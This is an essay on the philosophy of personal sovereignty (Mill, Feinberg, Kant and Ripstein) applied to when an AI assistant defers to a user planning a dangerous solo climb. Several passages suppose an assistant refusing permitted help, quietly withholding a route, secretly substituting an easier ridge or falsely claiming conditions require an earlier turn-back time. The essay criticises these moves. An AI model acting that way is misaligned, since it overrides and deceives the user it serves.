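# Personal sovereignty over self-regarding matters as a rule for when AI assistants should defer

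## What it means for an assistant to defer

Personal sovereignty is a person's authority to decide matters within her own domain, whether or not she decides well. Philosophers and lawyers have mostly treated it as a limit on governments. They ask, for instance, whether a state may ban a drug or require motorcycle helmets to protect the people it restrains. The same question arises for AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, because people bring them decisions about their own health, money and relationships and want help carrying those decisions out. A deference rule specifies when an assistant should treat the user's decision as settling what the assistant does.

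Companies that build assistants have begun to write such rules down, in general terms. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should think and act, Anthropic asks Claude to respect users' right to decide about things "within their own life and purview". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) announced a new edition of the company's public guidance for its models, rebuilt around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. It is much less clear how far a person's purview extends and what an assistant owes them within it. Anthropic calls the question of how much latitude to give users "frankly, a difficult one".

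### The solo climb

Suppose an adult asks an assistant to help her plan a solo winter climb on a mountain where climbers die most years. She wants a route, a kit list, a day-by-day schedule and a time to turn back, but she has not asked whether she should go. The assistant knows only what she tells it. She says she has climbed in winter before, but never alone or on this mountain. She mentions no children, and nothing in her message suggests distress or confusion.

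The best-known case for leaving the choice to her is in the English philosopher John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good, physical or moral, does not justify it. "Over himself, over his own body and mind," Mill wrote, "the individual is sovereign."

Gonçalo Almeida Ribeiro (2017), in *A Pluralist Case for the Harm Principle*, separates two claims within the principle. The first is that preventing harm to others can be a good ground for restraining someone. The second is that neither a person's own good nor the immorality of what he does can be a good ground for restraining him. Only the part about a person's own good bears on the climber. Ribeiro also points out that Mill objected as strongly to the pressure of public opinion as to legal coercion, which matters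 here because an assistant cannot fine or imprison anyone.

Mill thought that people could respect a person's sovereignty and still reason with him, plead with him and give him unwanted advice, so long as they neither compelled him nor punished him for ignoring it. His example is a man about to cross a bridge that others know to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, they may seize him and turn him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if harm is possible rather than certain, only he can judge whether his reasons for crossing are worth the risk, and others should warn him and then let him go. The climb is a danger of this second sort, since it may kill her but probably will not.

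Mill was a utilitarian who judged rules by their effects on human interests, so he based his argument on who is likely to decide well, not on a basic right. A person cares more than anyone else how his own life goes, and he knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders can. Outsiders who overrule him have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false and which they may misapply to him even when they are true. An assistant with one short message from a stranger is in much the same position. If she is planning to climb a mountain, the assistant may know its accident record better than she does, so Mill's point about knowledge does not entirely favour her. But the assistant can learn only from her what the climb is worth to her.

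### Self-regarding conduct, paternalism and competence

Mill's claim covers only self-regarding decisions, meaning those that directly and primarily affect the person who makes them, or affect others only with their consent. He wrote "directly, and in the first instance" because he knew that almost anything a person does to himself can affect others through him. Mill still counted a decision as self-regarding if it caused the person's family grief, but not if it broke a definite duty to someone, as when a father's extravagance leaves him unable to support his children. The climb looks self-regarding as she describes it, but a rescue team or a small child at home would complicate that judgment, and a full test has to deal with both.

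Paternalism is acting against or around a person's will for her own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism* gives three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without that person's consent, and does so only because it believes the interference will benefit her. Nir Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a somewhat wider definition that also includes interference with a person's decision-making. Both definitions cover omissions, so an assistant could be acting paternalistically if it omitted the quickest method from its answer in the hope that the user would give up, even if it forbade her nothing.

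Paternalism may be soft or hard. Richard Arneson's encyclopedia entry *Paternalism* (1998) defines the soft version as the doctrine that paternalism can be justified only when the person has not made a substantially voluntary choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a variant of the bridge example in which the man speaks only Japanese and nobody present can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is damaged. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist would let him, even if he would die. A hard paternalist thinks it may be right, at least sometimes, to stop him anyway.

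Competence, which lawyers usually call capacity, is the ability to make a given decision. A person's choice has authority only if she is competent to make it. Mill excluded children from his principle, and in the bridge case he also made an exception for anyone delirious or too agitated to reflect. But voluntariness comes in degrees, and most people who write to an assistant late at night are somewhere between delirious and perfectly calm.

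### What the assistant can do

An assistant that receives the climber's request has roughly six responses open to it.

| Response | For the climb | Does the assistant defer? |
|---|---|---|
| Help without comment | It writes the whole plan and does not mention the danger | Yes |
| Help and state the risks | It writes the same plan and adds what the avalanche and weather risks are | Yes |
| Ask a question first | It asks about her experience, or whether she has seen the avalanche forecast | Depends on what it does with the answer |
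| Help with part | It draws up the kit list and the schedule but gives no route | Not on the part it withholds, if it does so for her own good |
| Decline | It tells her that it will not plan the climb | No |
| Act against the request | It quietly substitutes an easier route, or contacts someone who might stop her | No |

The test in the right-hand column is whether her decision to go determines what the assistant does, regardless of how polite the assistant is. It can refuse gently without deferring, and it can warn her bluntly about frostbite and still defer by writing her an excellent plan.

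That is why stating the risks counts as deferring. Mill thought the law could make a seller label a poison without infringing the buyer's liberty, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what he is holding. A true account of the avalanche danger serves the same purpose. Anthropic likewise says that if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns and should then try to fix it the user's way. But an assistant is no longer deferring if it inflates the odds of death, or repeats the warning in every reply until she gives up, because it is then trying to replace her decision with its own.

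Questions are harder to classify, because an assistant can ask the same question for different reasons. It may ask "Have you climbed at this altitude before?" simply because it needs the answer to write a sensible schedule. It may also be checking whether she understands what she is taking on, as the soft paternalist does in Mill's bridge case, and it still defers if it plans the climb once she has answered. It no longer defers if it asks why she wants to go and helps only when it finds the reason good enough. It is then judging her motive, and in the bridge case Mill leaves that judgement to the person taking the risk.

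Whether partial help counts as deference depends on why the assistant left something out. An assistant helping a climber plan a trip might leave out the route because it has no current snow data and could only guess. That omission reflects a limit on its ability, not a failure to defer. If it could describe the route but withholds it because it thinks she should not be up there, it has declined to help on that point. It should at least tell her that the route is missing so that she can look for one elsewhere. Otherwise she may think the plan is complete and set off with it.

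An assistant that declines to help is not deferring, since the climber's decision does not settle what the assistant does. She still makes the decision, though, and can buy a guidebook. Whether refusing intrudes on her sovereignty is disputed. An assistant can also act against her request while appearing to help. Suppose it predicts that after a week's thought she would prefer an easier ridge, and plans that ridge while letting her believe it is the climb she asked for. This is paternalism on either of the definitions above, because the assistant has worked around her will for her own good and without her knowledge.

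OpenAI addresses this temptation in a passage of its new Model Spec, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). The company allows its models to raise overlooked consequences and help a user reflect, but tells them not to treat a prediction of what she might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Its example is an angry email that the sender might regret. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new edition's examples teach little about difficult cases because several considerations favour the same answer, and the email does seem easier than the climb. The sender loses almost nothing by waiting until morning, and the regret is easy to foresee. The climber may have wanted this for ten years, and might never be grateful to the assistant for a delay.

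### Whose decision, how wise, and who must help

People arguing about requests like hers tend to treat three questions as one: whose decision it is, whether the decision is wise, and whether the assistant must help carry it out.

Even if the climb is unwise, and climbing the same face in April with a partner would give her nearly everything she wants at a fraction of the risk, the decision is still hers, just as a voter who chooses a poor candidate keeps her vote. Likewise, a husband who has an excellent plan for how his wife should spend her winter has no right to make that decision for her.

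Her right to decide does not by itself oblige anyone to help her. A mountain guide can believe that the climb is entirely hers to attempt and still turn the job down. Mill's text supports treating help as optional. He held that others may advise a person to do anything that person may do, and he hesitated only over advisers who make a living by encouraging what society considers an evil, such as the keeper of a gambling house. So helping her is permissible. But he also allowed people to act on their low opinion of someone's choices by avoiding his company, or by preferring others when they hand out optional favours. He was thinking of neighbours and acquaintances, not of a service that a company offers to the public, so it is uncertain how much of that freedom carries over to an assistant.

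An assistant can also have reasons to help that don't depend on sovereignty. Anthropic tells Claude that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. If the climber is going anyway, a refusal may only mean that she goes with a worse plan and no turn-back time.

Both the assistant and the user can confuse these questions. An assistant that says "I won't plan this, because it is too dangerous for you" judges the plan unwise and refuses to help without considering whose decision it is. A user who replies "it's my life, so you have to help" assumes that authority over her own life entitles her to someone else's assistance, but that entitlement needs a separate argument.

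Anthropic's guidance leaves it unclear whether the user's authority over a decision is final. The phrase "right to decide" suggests that it is, but Anthropic lists that right next to the user's long-term wellbeing and asks Claude to balance the two along with other considerations. Philosophers also disagree about whether personal sovereignty is decisive or is one consideration to weigh against others.

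### Three positions

Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, compared a person's authority over her own domain to a sovereign state's authority over its territory. Within that domain, her voluntary choice is final, no matter how much good others could do her by overruling it.

Arthur Ripstein defends the Kantian position in *Beyond the Harm Principle*. It starts from independence, which a person has when no one else decides how she uses her own means, that is, her body, abilities and property. Anyone who takes over that decision wrongs her, even if he leaves her no worse off. Ripstein would therefore replace Mill's harm principle with what he calls the sovereignty principle.

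Other philosophers treat sovereignty as one interest to weigh against others, such as the person's safety and her future ability to make choices. They can accept hard paternalism when the harm is grave enough. Thaddeus Pope (2003) argues in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* that restricting even a substantially autonomous, self-regarding choice is sometimes justified.

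## Feinberg's view: a person is sovereign as a state is sovereign

Feinberg compared persons to states in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (1983), a lecture to American lawyers. He reused the comparison, partly word for word, in *Harm to Self* (1986), his book on whether the criminal law may protect people from themselves. He begins by distinguishing four senses of personal autonomy. It can mean the capacity to govern oneself, which people have to different degrees; the condition of actually governing oneself; an ideal of character that grows out of that condition; or the authority to govern oneself, which Feinberg holds to be absolute within a person's own boundaries. A woman who lets her friends run her life is not governing herself, but she keeps the authority to do so, and they may not marry her off without her agreement.

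The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and its oldest recorded use in English, from 1623, concerns states. Feinberg therefore thinks that calling a person autonomous is probably a political metaphor. But in modern politics, autonomy has come to mean something weaker than sovereignty. A government can grant a region autonomy and later take it back, whereas a sovereign state holds its authority by right and not as a grant from anyone else. If a woman had only the autonomy that regions have, somebody could withdraw it when she used it badly. Feinberg wants the stronger idea for persons, so he prefers to speak of personal sovereignty.

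Feinberg treats this authority as natural, not as the product of a contract or a grant. Only philosophical sceptics, he observes, question whether Peru alone may govern Peru. A people with enough in common and its own territory is sovereign by nature. Most adults are more unified than any nation, since their memories, loyalties and preferences belong to a single self, so the case for treating them as natural sovereigns should be at least as strong. Feinberg admits that he cannot demonstrate any of this, but he hopes readers will recognise an attitude they already take towards their own lives when they call something "no one else's business".

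### Authority and small incursions

A state has the right to make decisions within its territory, even bad ones. If Peru adopts a ruinous budget, its neighbours may advise against it, but they may not send in officials to write a better one. Feinberg argues that a person is sovereign in the same way. Anyone who forces her to act for the sake of her health, her wealth or even her future freedom violates her sovereignty, however kind the motive, just as an army violates a state's sovereignty by crossing its border.

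On Feinberg's account, even a small intrusion infringes sovereignty. A single foreign fishing boat in a country's waters does so as surely as a squadron of fighter jets over the capital, although the jets are a much more serious infringement. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, by contrast, defended laws that make sailors carry life preservers on the ground that they reduce the risk of harm while interfering only trivially with freedom. Feinberg replied, "There is no such thing as a 'trivial interference' with personal sovereignty." He held that only another sovereign's claims can be weighed against sovereignty, as when a state acts in self-defence.

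### What lies inside the boundary

Feinberg begins with a person's sovereignty over her body, which makes her consent both necessary and sufficient for what others do to it. A surgeon may not sterilise her without her consent, and if she asks for the operation and a surgeon is willing, the state may not forbid it as wicked or imprudent. Her domain also includes her land, her belongings, her personal information and some breathing space around her, which shrinks to almost nothing on a crowded street. Her most basic right is to decide how to live, including what to study, which career to enter, whether and whom to marry, which church to join and whether to have children.

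Like Mill, Feinberg limits this sovereignty to self-regarding decisions. His test case is a hard-working bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor alone every evening and gets up fresh for work. The drinking affects others a little. The man contributes less to the economy than he might, neglects his talents, saddens the colleagues who like him and sets a bad example to anyone who knows. Feinberg asks his audience to imagine one country invading another because the second was doing too little for the world economy, neglecting its culture, making other nations sad and setting a bad example to new ones. The comparison between people and states is most useful here, as a check on whether an effect on others is serious enough to count.

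Feinberg also considered a narrower boundary, under which a person is sovereign only over choices that shape their life as a whole. The choice to wear a seat belt would then fall outside the domain, and a liberal could accept a law requiring seat belts without claiming that safety outweighs sovereignty. He compared this to a fishing treaty that sets the limit of territorial waters at three miles instead of twelve, which violates no state's sovereignty if all the signatories accept it. Mountain climbing would still fall within the domain for people whose life plans give it a central part.

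But he thought the narrower line was hard to apply without being arbitrary. As the law stood in 1983, the US Supreme Court's right to privacy covered watching pornography at home but not taking drugs there. The same choice can also matter more to one person than to another. Most motorcyclists who dislike helmets find them a small nuisance, but others ride to feel the wind in their hair and hate the helmet as a symbol of petty caution. An assistant would have the same trouble, because a request for a kit list rarely shows how much the trip matters to the user. The company behind the assistant might draw up its own list of choices important enough to respect, but it would then resemble the powerful fishing nation in Feinberg's example, which forces a small country to accept a line that applies to nobody else.

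### A person's right and her good

Philosophers disagree about whether a person keeps the right to choose when her choice is bad for her. Some base the right on her own good, because people usually do better when they decide for themselves. Feinberg mostly reads Mill this way. On this view, the right lapses in the rare cases where outsiders can tell that her choice will hurt her, so it isn't sovereign in Feinberg's sense. Mill sometimes seems ready to claim that interference always does a person more harm than it prevents, which would let a utilitarian oppose all paternalism. Feinberg answers that Mill showed only that interference always does some harm and usually defeats its own purpose, so some paternalism could still be justified.

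Others give a person's right to decide and her good equal weight and balance them case by case. Feinberg objects that this leaves her authority incomplete even over matters that concern nobody else. He holds that the right is as basic as the good and takes priority over it. A life that someone risks through rashness, he says, "belongs to him and to no one else", so the decision is his too. Feinberg's claim is about who decides, though the phrase sounds like a claim to own oneself. Thrasher (2020), in *Self-Ownership as Personal Sovereignty*, argues that self-ownership fell out of favour because its most popular version treats it as property and ties it to libertarian politics. A reader can accept Feinberg's claim without holding any particular view about taxes or markets.

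So far Feinberg has shown only that the rival views are not theories of sovereignty, which their defenders could accept. To argue for his own view, he asks the reader to imagine being the person whom others want to stop. She may have a fact wrong, and then she will be glad to be corrected. She may know the facts but disagree with the others about which risks are reasonable, given what she values, and then she will not want their values to replace hers. Or she may expect the choice to be bad for her and make it anyway, for a cause or for someone she loves. Feinberg argues that a reader who would not want to be overruled in those situations has no good reason to want anyone else overruled in them. Even a person who later regrets her choice may not wish that others had forced her to choose differently.

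The argument is strong for disagreements about values but weaker for regret, because some people do wish that somebody had stopped them. Losing the power to decide may also be a serious loss without being the worst one. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, finds it implausible that any right should hold whatever the consequences.

### Where persons and states differ

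States bind themselves by treaty, and many have agreed to let in foreign ships that they could otherwise keep out. This does little to weaken Feinberg's view, since the power to make a binding agreement is itself part of sovereignty. People use the same power when they sign a lease or make a promise. If the climber has promised her brother that she will never climb alone, she has limited her own freedom, and her brother, unlike a well-meaning stranger, can complain if she breaks her word.

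Humanitarian intervention looks like a more serious threat to Feinberg's comparison. In 2005 the world's heads of state and government accepted a responsibility to protect populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* gives the text they adopted. Other states are prepared to act collectively through the Security Council if a state manifestly fails to protect its people from these crimes and peaceful means are inadequate. If even states are not absolutely sovereign, the comparison seems a poor basis for saying that persons are.

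Feinberg had already answered this in 1983. Outsiders who intervene against a murderous government are defending people who have rights of their own, but a person's desires, organs and limbs have no rights that others could defend by interfering in her affairs. In *Two concepts of sovereignty*, Annan (1999), then UN secretary-general, set "individual sovereignty", meaning each person's fundamental freedom, beside the sovereignty of states. He similarly argued that the UN charter aims to protect human beings, not those who abuse them. Respect for persons is a reason to limit what states may do, but not a reason to limit a person's authority over herself.

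This answer assumes that someone remains one person throughout her life. The critic Donald Regan suggested that a motorcyclist who stops being reckless after a crash becomes, in the relevant respect, a different person, who deserved protection from the earlier one. Her future selves would then be related to her roughly as citizens are to a state. Feinberg replies that after the crash she still has the same name, marriage and debts, and has only become more careful.

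Competence is a harder problem for Feinberg. He lets parents restrain small children for their own good, and in *Harm to Self* he allows others to stop an adult whose choice is not voluntary enough. States today face no such test, though the League of Nations applied one after the First World War when it placed peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" under the tutelage of "advanced nations". The UN General Assembly (1960) rejected this, declaring that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". Arneson adds that a nation may act on delusions without losing its right to govern itself, so a strict reading of the analogy would protect a person's deluded choices too.

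Feinberg could reply that a state has to make a decision before anyone can respect it. In one of his examples, the Canadian Parliament votes unanimously, under its own constitutional rules, to make Canada the fifty-first American state, and foreign powers violate Canada's sovereignty by preventing it. A forged decree, or a vote with soldiers in the chamber, would not be Canada's decision. Coercion and delirium undermine a person's choice in much the same way. Ignorance fits the analogy less well, because a law that a parliament passes based on false statistics is still the law. Feinberg therefore needs a reason other than the analogy for requiring that a person know the relevant facts.

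Another difference is that treaties and conventions fix the borders between countries, whereas Feinberg concedes that the boundaries of the personal domain are "entirely obscure and controversial". He points out that a distinction with doubtful cases can still be useful, like the one between night and day. But all-or-nothing protection makes mistakes about the doubtful cases serious. If the danger to a rescue team puts the climb just outside the personal domain, the climber's decision is no longer final, only one consideration among several.

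In *Book Review*, a lawyer's assessment of *Harm to Self*, Stick (1988) doubted the comparison. He argued that people in a modern society depend on one another far more than nations do, and that national sovereignty is not an attractive ideal because it does much to keep international affairs lawless. Feinberg had already granted that the system of nation-states has a sorry record of wars. He proposed thinking of persons as people have thought of nations in the past, even if nobody continues to think of nations that way. Stick also suspected that the analogy seems credible only because of the case against paternalism, and adds no support of its own. If so, it would fail as a proof, but Feinberg had not offered it as one. He can still claim to have made clear what absolute authority over one's own life would involve, including consequences that many of its supporters would rather avoid.

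### Selling oneself into slavery

Mill thought the law was right to treat a contract to sell oneself into slavery as void. He argued that we leave a person's choices alone out of regard for his liberty, and a man who sells himself gives up all future use of it, so the principle of freedom cannot require that he be "free not to be free". Feinberg points out that this argument, on its most natural reading, appeals to the man's long-term good, of which freedom is one part. Anyone who accepts it has accepted a paternalistic reason, which a state could also use against other choices that close off a person's options.

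Feinberg distinguishes a person's freedom, meaning the options open to him, from his authority to decide. A rational person may trade freedom for other goods, and his authority includes the authority to make that trade. He could even give up the authority itself, as Canada could vote to stop being a separate country. Feinberg imagines a benevolent man who agrees to become a slave for ten million dollars, which the buyer pays in advance to a cause such as medical research. If the man chooses voluntarily and knows what he is doing, anyone who stops him violates his sovereignty. Feinberg asks whether the bargain is any stranger than risking one's life to race motorcycles or climb mountains.

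Yet Feinberg does not want the law to enforce the contract, and he looks for reasons that do not depend on the slave's own good. Declining to enforce it forbids nothing, since the man can still serve his master for as long as he likes. If the man wants slavery for its own sake, out of religious humility for instance, he hardly needs a contract. If he wants the money for his cause and later runs away, enforcement would mean organising manhunts, bringing him back in irons and prosecuting anyone who helped him. That would demoralise the public and harm the interests of many other people. There are also some duties he cannot sign away. If his master orders him to kill someone, he is responsible for the killing, because he had no power to give up the victim's right to live.

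These reasons explain the law well enough, but they leave Feinberg committed to saying that a slave who changes his mind has no complaint on grounds of autonomy if his master holds him to a voluntary bargain. Feinberg accepts this, but adds that standing by while someone suffers abjectly for an earlier choice may be inhumane "to such a degree that it cannot rightly be done". This concession covers people who now want a way out, and does not permit anyone to stop a person who still wants to go ahead. Even so, it lets mercy override a commitment that sovereignty made binding, which fits poorly with his claim that sovereignty outweighs every kind of reason for intervening.

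### The rule for the climb

Feinberg's view implies that if a decision lies within the user's domain and she makes it voluntarily enough, the danger to her gives an assistant no reason to depart from what she asks.

The rule goes somewhat further than Feinberg did. His book is about criminal law, and he accepted that a government might tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. Arneson cannot find a clear statement from him on whether a private person may, for example, exaggerate the risks of smoking to a friend for her own good. The lecture is broader and condemns anyone who uses force to substitute his own judgement for another person's, but an assistant uses no force. Feinberg also makes a patient's right to an operation depend on finding a willing surgeon, so the rule covers what an assistant that respects a person's sovereignty would do once it is willing to help, and leaves open whether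 it has to be willing.

The solo climb falls within the wider boundary even if it is a whim, and within the narrower one if climbing is central to the climber's life. Nothing in her message suggests coercion or confusion, so the assistant writes the whole plan, including the route, and tells her about the avalanche risk in case she has misjudged it. It does not weigh her chance of dying against the value of her freedom. It treats a very dangerous route the same way as a fairly safe one, except that it may look for better evidence that she understands the danger. This is because Feinberg asks for a more fully voluntary choice as the possible harm becomes more serious and harder to reverse.

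Feinberg's view also rules out small kindnesses done behind her back. Suppose the assistant sets her turn-back time an hour earlier than the conditions call for and tells her that the conditions require it. She loses very little and may be safer, but the assistant has violated her sovereignty, as a foreign fishing boat violates a state's by entering its waters. It could have recommended the earlier time openly and left the choice to her.

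Her authority also extends to her own future. She might tell the assistant to hold her to a two o'clock turn-back time whatever she says on the day, then message from the ridge at half past two asking for the quickest way to the summit. Feinberg thinks Odysseus's sailors were right to leave him tied to the mast while the Sirens sang, because he had ordered them beforehand to ignore his pleas. If the climber is exhausted and short of oxygen, her earlier instruction should likewise prevail, and the assistant should tell her to turn back. Under Feinberg's theory, this holds even if she is clear-headed on the ridge, provided she had freely given up the right to change her mind. Many people who agree with him about Odysseus will find that much harder to accept.

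## The Kantian view: each person has charge of her own means

Feinberg modeled personal authority on the relations between states, whereas the German philosopher Immanuel Kant had started, almost two centuries earlier, from the relations between private people. In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), his work on law and justice, Kant held that every human being has one original right simply by being human. This is the right to freedom, which he defined as independence from being constrained by another person's choice, to the extent that everyone else can have the same independence. Arthur Ripstein, a Canadian philosopher of law, built a political theory on this definition in the article *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) and the book *Force and Freedom* (2009).

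Mill and Feinberg mostly asked when a state may stop someone from doing what she wants. In *Authority and Coercion*, Ripstein argues that political philosophy should first ask how private people may treat one another, and justify the state's powers on that basis. An assistant is more like a private party than a state, so Ripstein's question suits it better than Mill's.

### Independence and means

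For Kant, a person's means are the body, abilities and property that she can rightfully use. They matter because choosing something, unlike wishing for it, requires taking some step towards it. A woman in chains can wish to be on a summit, but to make the summit her purpose she needs means of her own with which to start towards it. If she needed someone's permission to use her legs or her savings, that person would decide which purposes she could adopt. Ripstein gives the example of a slave whose kind master allows him a great deal. The slave is still unfree, because everything he does is subject to the master's discretion.

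Independence is therefore a relation between people, not a measure of how much someone can do. The climber becomes less independent if a neighbour locks her boots in his shed, but not if a storm closes the mountain or a good tent costs more than she can afford.

Wright (2022), in *Kantian Freedom as "Purposiveness"*, sets out the two ways one person can violate another's independence according to Ripstein's *Force and Freedom*. He can injure her by destroying her means or restricting her use of them, as he would by handcuffing a pianist. Or he can usurp her means by using them for a purpose she has not chosen. Ripstein imagines a dentist who secretly fluoridates the teeth of a campaigner against fluoride. Her teeth are probably better for it, but the dentist wrongs her because the decision was hers to make. Ripstein takes usurping to be the more basic violation.

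### The uninvited nap

The main example in *Beyond the Harm Principle* is a harmless trespass. While a woman is out, a stranger lets himself into her house without damaging the lock and takes a nap in her bed. He brings his own sheets, wears a hairnet and lint-free pyjamas, and leaves everything as he found it. He has still wronged her, because he used her home for his own purpose without her permission. If she had agreed, there would have been nothing wrong with the nap.

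Mill's harm principle cannot easily explain why the law may forbid the nap. Under Ripstein's sovereignty principle, the state may forbid conduct only if it interferes with another person's authority over her own means, and the nap does. Ripstein says much the same about a stranger who rummages through someone's belongings. A follower of Mill may call this an invasion of privacy, but Ripstein thinks it violates the owner's freedom, since she should be the one to decide what her things are used for.

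Harm can also occur without a wrong. In *Kant, Ripstein, and the Circle of Freedom*, Valentini retells Ripstein's case of Sam, who opens a shop next to John's, sells similar goods more cheaply and draws away John's customers. John may lose his livelihood, which is far worse than having his bed used for an afternoon without his knowledge. But Sam has used nothing that belongs to John, since the customers were never John's. Ripstein takes the same view of someone who removes his own fence and so exposes a neighbour's land to the wind.

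Defenders of the harm principle have answers to both cases. For the purposes of criminal law, Feinberg counts a setback to someone's interests as a harm only if it results from wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* points out that this explains why the defeated business rival doesn't count as harmed, but also lets critics object that the wrong then seems to explain more than the setback does. *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023) describes a similar criticism, that if defenders of the harm principle need an idea of personal sovereignty to apply it, they may not need the idea of harm at all.

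In *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, Victor Tadros distinguishes the claim that the law may forbid only harmful acts from the claim that it may forbid an act only if the ban prevents harm. A ban on trespass could be justified under the second claim even though the nap hurts nobody, because people feel safer at home if strangers may not come in. Tadros rejects both claims as principles of criminal law, along with the claim that the law may forbid only wrongful interference with another's sovereignty, though he finds some truth in each. The safety of homes is a good reason to have a law against trespass, but it does not explain what the stranger did to this owner. An assistant needs that explanation more than a theory of legislation, because it has to decide how to treat one person.

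Colin Bird replied to Ripstein in *Harm versus sovereignty*, and Ripstein answered in *Legal moralism and the harm principle* (2007). Legal moralism is the view that an act's immorality can justify prohibiting it even if the act harms and wrongs nobody. Many liberals value the harm principle as a barrier against legal moralism, so anyone who gives it up needs another barrier. The sovereignty principle provides one, because under it the law may forbid a harmless act only when the act wrongs somebody. The law may therefore forbid the stranger's nap, which wrongs the owner of the bed, but it may not forbid two men from having consensual sex at home, because they use nobody's means without permission, however strongly the neighbours disapprove.

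### A domain without a ranking of interests

Applying Feinberg's boundary requires judging how a choice affects others. His solitary drinker's habit stays self-regarding only because its effects on others are too slight or indirect to count. The narrower boundary that Feinberg considered requires judging which choices are central to a person's life. Ripstein needs neither judgement, because he asks whose means a decision would use and whether that person has agreed. A motorcyclist without a helmet risks her own head on her own motorcycle, so it makes no difference whether she loves the wind in her hair or merely dislikes the strap.

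This domain includes more than self-regarding decisions. Sam's decision to open his shop is not self-regarding, because it badly affects John, but it is still Sam's to make.

Ripstein also has less need of the comparison with states. A government is supposed to use its powers for its people, whereas an owner may use her things for any purpose she likes, so long as she does not wrong anyone else. In his later book *Private Wrongs* (2016), Ripstein writes of a person's "authority" over her body and property instead of her "sovereignty". Gardner, in *Ripstein on Private Authority*, prefers the new word but questions what justifies the authority. For Ripstein, what you say about your body and property goes "simply because of your say-so". Gardner agrees that even a foolish decision can settle what others may do. His examples are a young man who has a giant squid tattooed across his face, and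 someone who leaves all her cash in a secret trust under a cousin addicted to gambling.

Gardner suggests, however, that people might have this authority for the same reason they should have democracy: they will sometimes misuse it, but every other arrangement is worse. If so, society could take some decisions out of a person's hands when the stakes were too high to risk even a few mistakes. Ripstein cannot accept this, because a person's authority would then depend on how well people generally use it. He derives it from the idea that no person is in charge of another. Gardner points out that this does not show that she is in charge of herself, since perhaps nobody is in charge of her. He recognises, though, that Ripstein is concerned with what others may do to her. Even the weaker conclusion, that no one else is in charge of her, would leave an assistant with no authority to overrule the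 climber.

### Circularity

To apply Ripstein's test, we have to know which means belong to whom. Valentini argues that Ripstein's answer is circular. Ripstein derives all rights from the right to freedom, which he defines as being able to use one's own means for one's own purposes without depending on another's will. "One's own" has to mean what one has a right to, or the police would violate a thief's freedom whenever they stopped him. The right to freedom then becomes a right to use whatever one has a right to, so it cannot determine what that is. In the case of the two shops, Valentini says, Ripstein assumes that people are entitled to whatever the free market brings them. The philosopher John Rawls, by contrast, thought that society should correct market results that became too unequal.

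Wright finds the same circularity in Ripstein's example of a shopper who buys the last quart of milk in a store. Ripstein says the shopper frustrates the next customer's plan but does not interfere with her power to use her own means. Wright answers that the second customer could have used her money to get milk that evening and now cannot, so by Ripstein's own definition she has lost some of her freedom. We see no wrong in this because we assume she had no claim to the milk. If the store were the only place near her home that sold fresh food, she might have a claim to it, but we cannot determine from Ripstein's definition of freedom whether she does.

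A defender of Ripstein can begin with the body. Hasan (2023), in *The Body in Kant's Doctrine of Right*, argues that Kant's ideas of agency and right both lead to the body, and that Kant's concept of "mine and thine" implies that it is wrong to touch a person, or what she is holding, without her consent. If so, her body is hers before anyone has worked out a theory of property. Wright accepts that a right to one's bodily powers may limit the circle, but only partly, because a society in which people had a right to nothing else would surely be unjust. If a woman is holding an apple, nobody can take it without interfering with her hand. Once she puts it down, her right to her body no longer protects the apple, so Kant needs a further argument to show that it can still be hers.

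Most questions about health and physical risk concern the body, and this defence is probably enough for those. It helps less with money, because the idea of independence alone does not settle whether a user may spend what is in a joint account. An assistant will have to look to the law and to the couple's agreements for that.

Valentini also finds the definition implausible in its own right. If only violations of rights restrict freedom, a burglar whom the state justly imprisons has lost no freedom. Ripstein describes the force rescuers use on a kidnapper as coercion, which suggests that he sometimes uses "freedom" in a more ordinary sense. Valentini proposes treating freedom as something people can have more or less of, and arguing openly about how much each person should have. This would remove the circularity, but someone would have to decide how to measure freedom, and perhaps which freedoms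 matter most. Ripstein's theory was attractive partly because it avoided such rankings.

Wright also objects to Ripstein's claim that someone who makes a threat chooses for his victim. Wright imagines a gunman who orders a man to dance. The man dances to stay alive, which is his own purpose, and a prouder man might refuse. Kant held that others can force a person to act but can never force him to have a purpose. Wright concludes that the gunman wrongs his victim by restricting his options, not by choosing for him. This seems a better description of the threat, but if Ripstein accepts it, he has to explain why some restrictions on options are wrongs and others, such as buying the last of the milk, are not.

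### Duties to oneself

Kant used the same idea, that nobody can force a purpose on another person, to explain why some duties are not for others to enforce. He thought people owe duties to themselves, and he condemned drunkenness and servility as well as suicide. In his view, Feinberg's solitary drinker does wrong by giving up his power to reason for a pleasant evening, but nobody may force him to stop. Kant allows force only to protect people's independence, and the drinker uses only his own body and gin. Kant also classes most duties to oneself as duties of virtue, which require a person to adopt an end. He holds that "only I myself can make something my end", so a neighbour who locked up the gin could keep the man sober but could not make him respect himself.

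The point about ends is weaker than it may seem, because the neighbour might be satisfied with sobriety alone. The stronger reason against using force is that the drinker has taken nothing from anyone.

A legal moralist could agree with Kant about the drinking but still reject this limit on force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Michael Moore, who accepts legal moralism, sees some reason to criminalise every kind of moral wrong, though liberty and other considerations often defeat it. For a Kantian there is no such reason, because the state has no general task of making people good.

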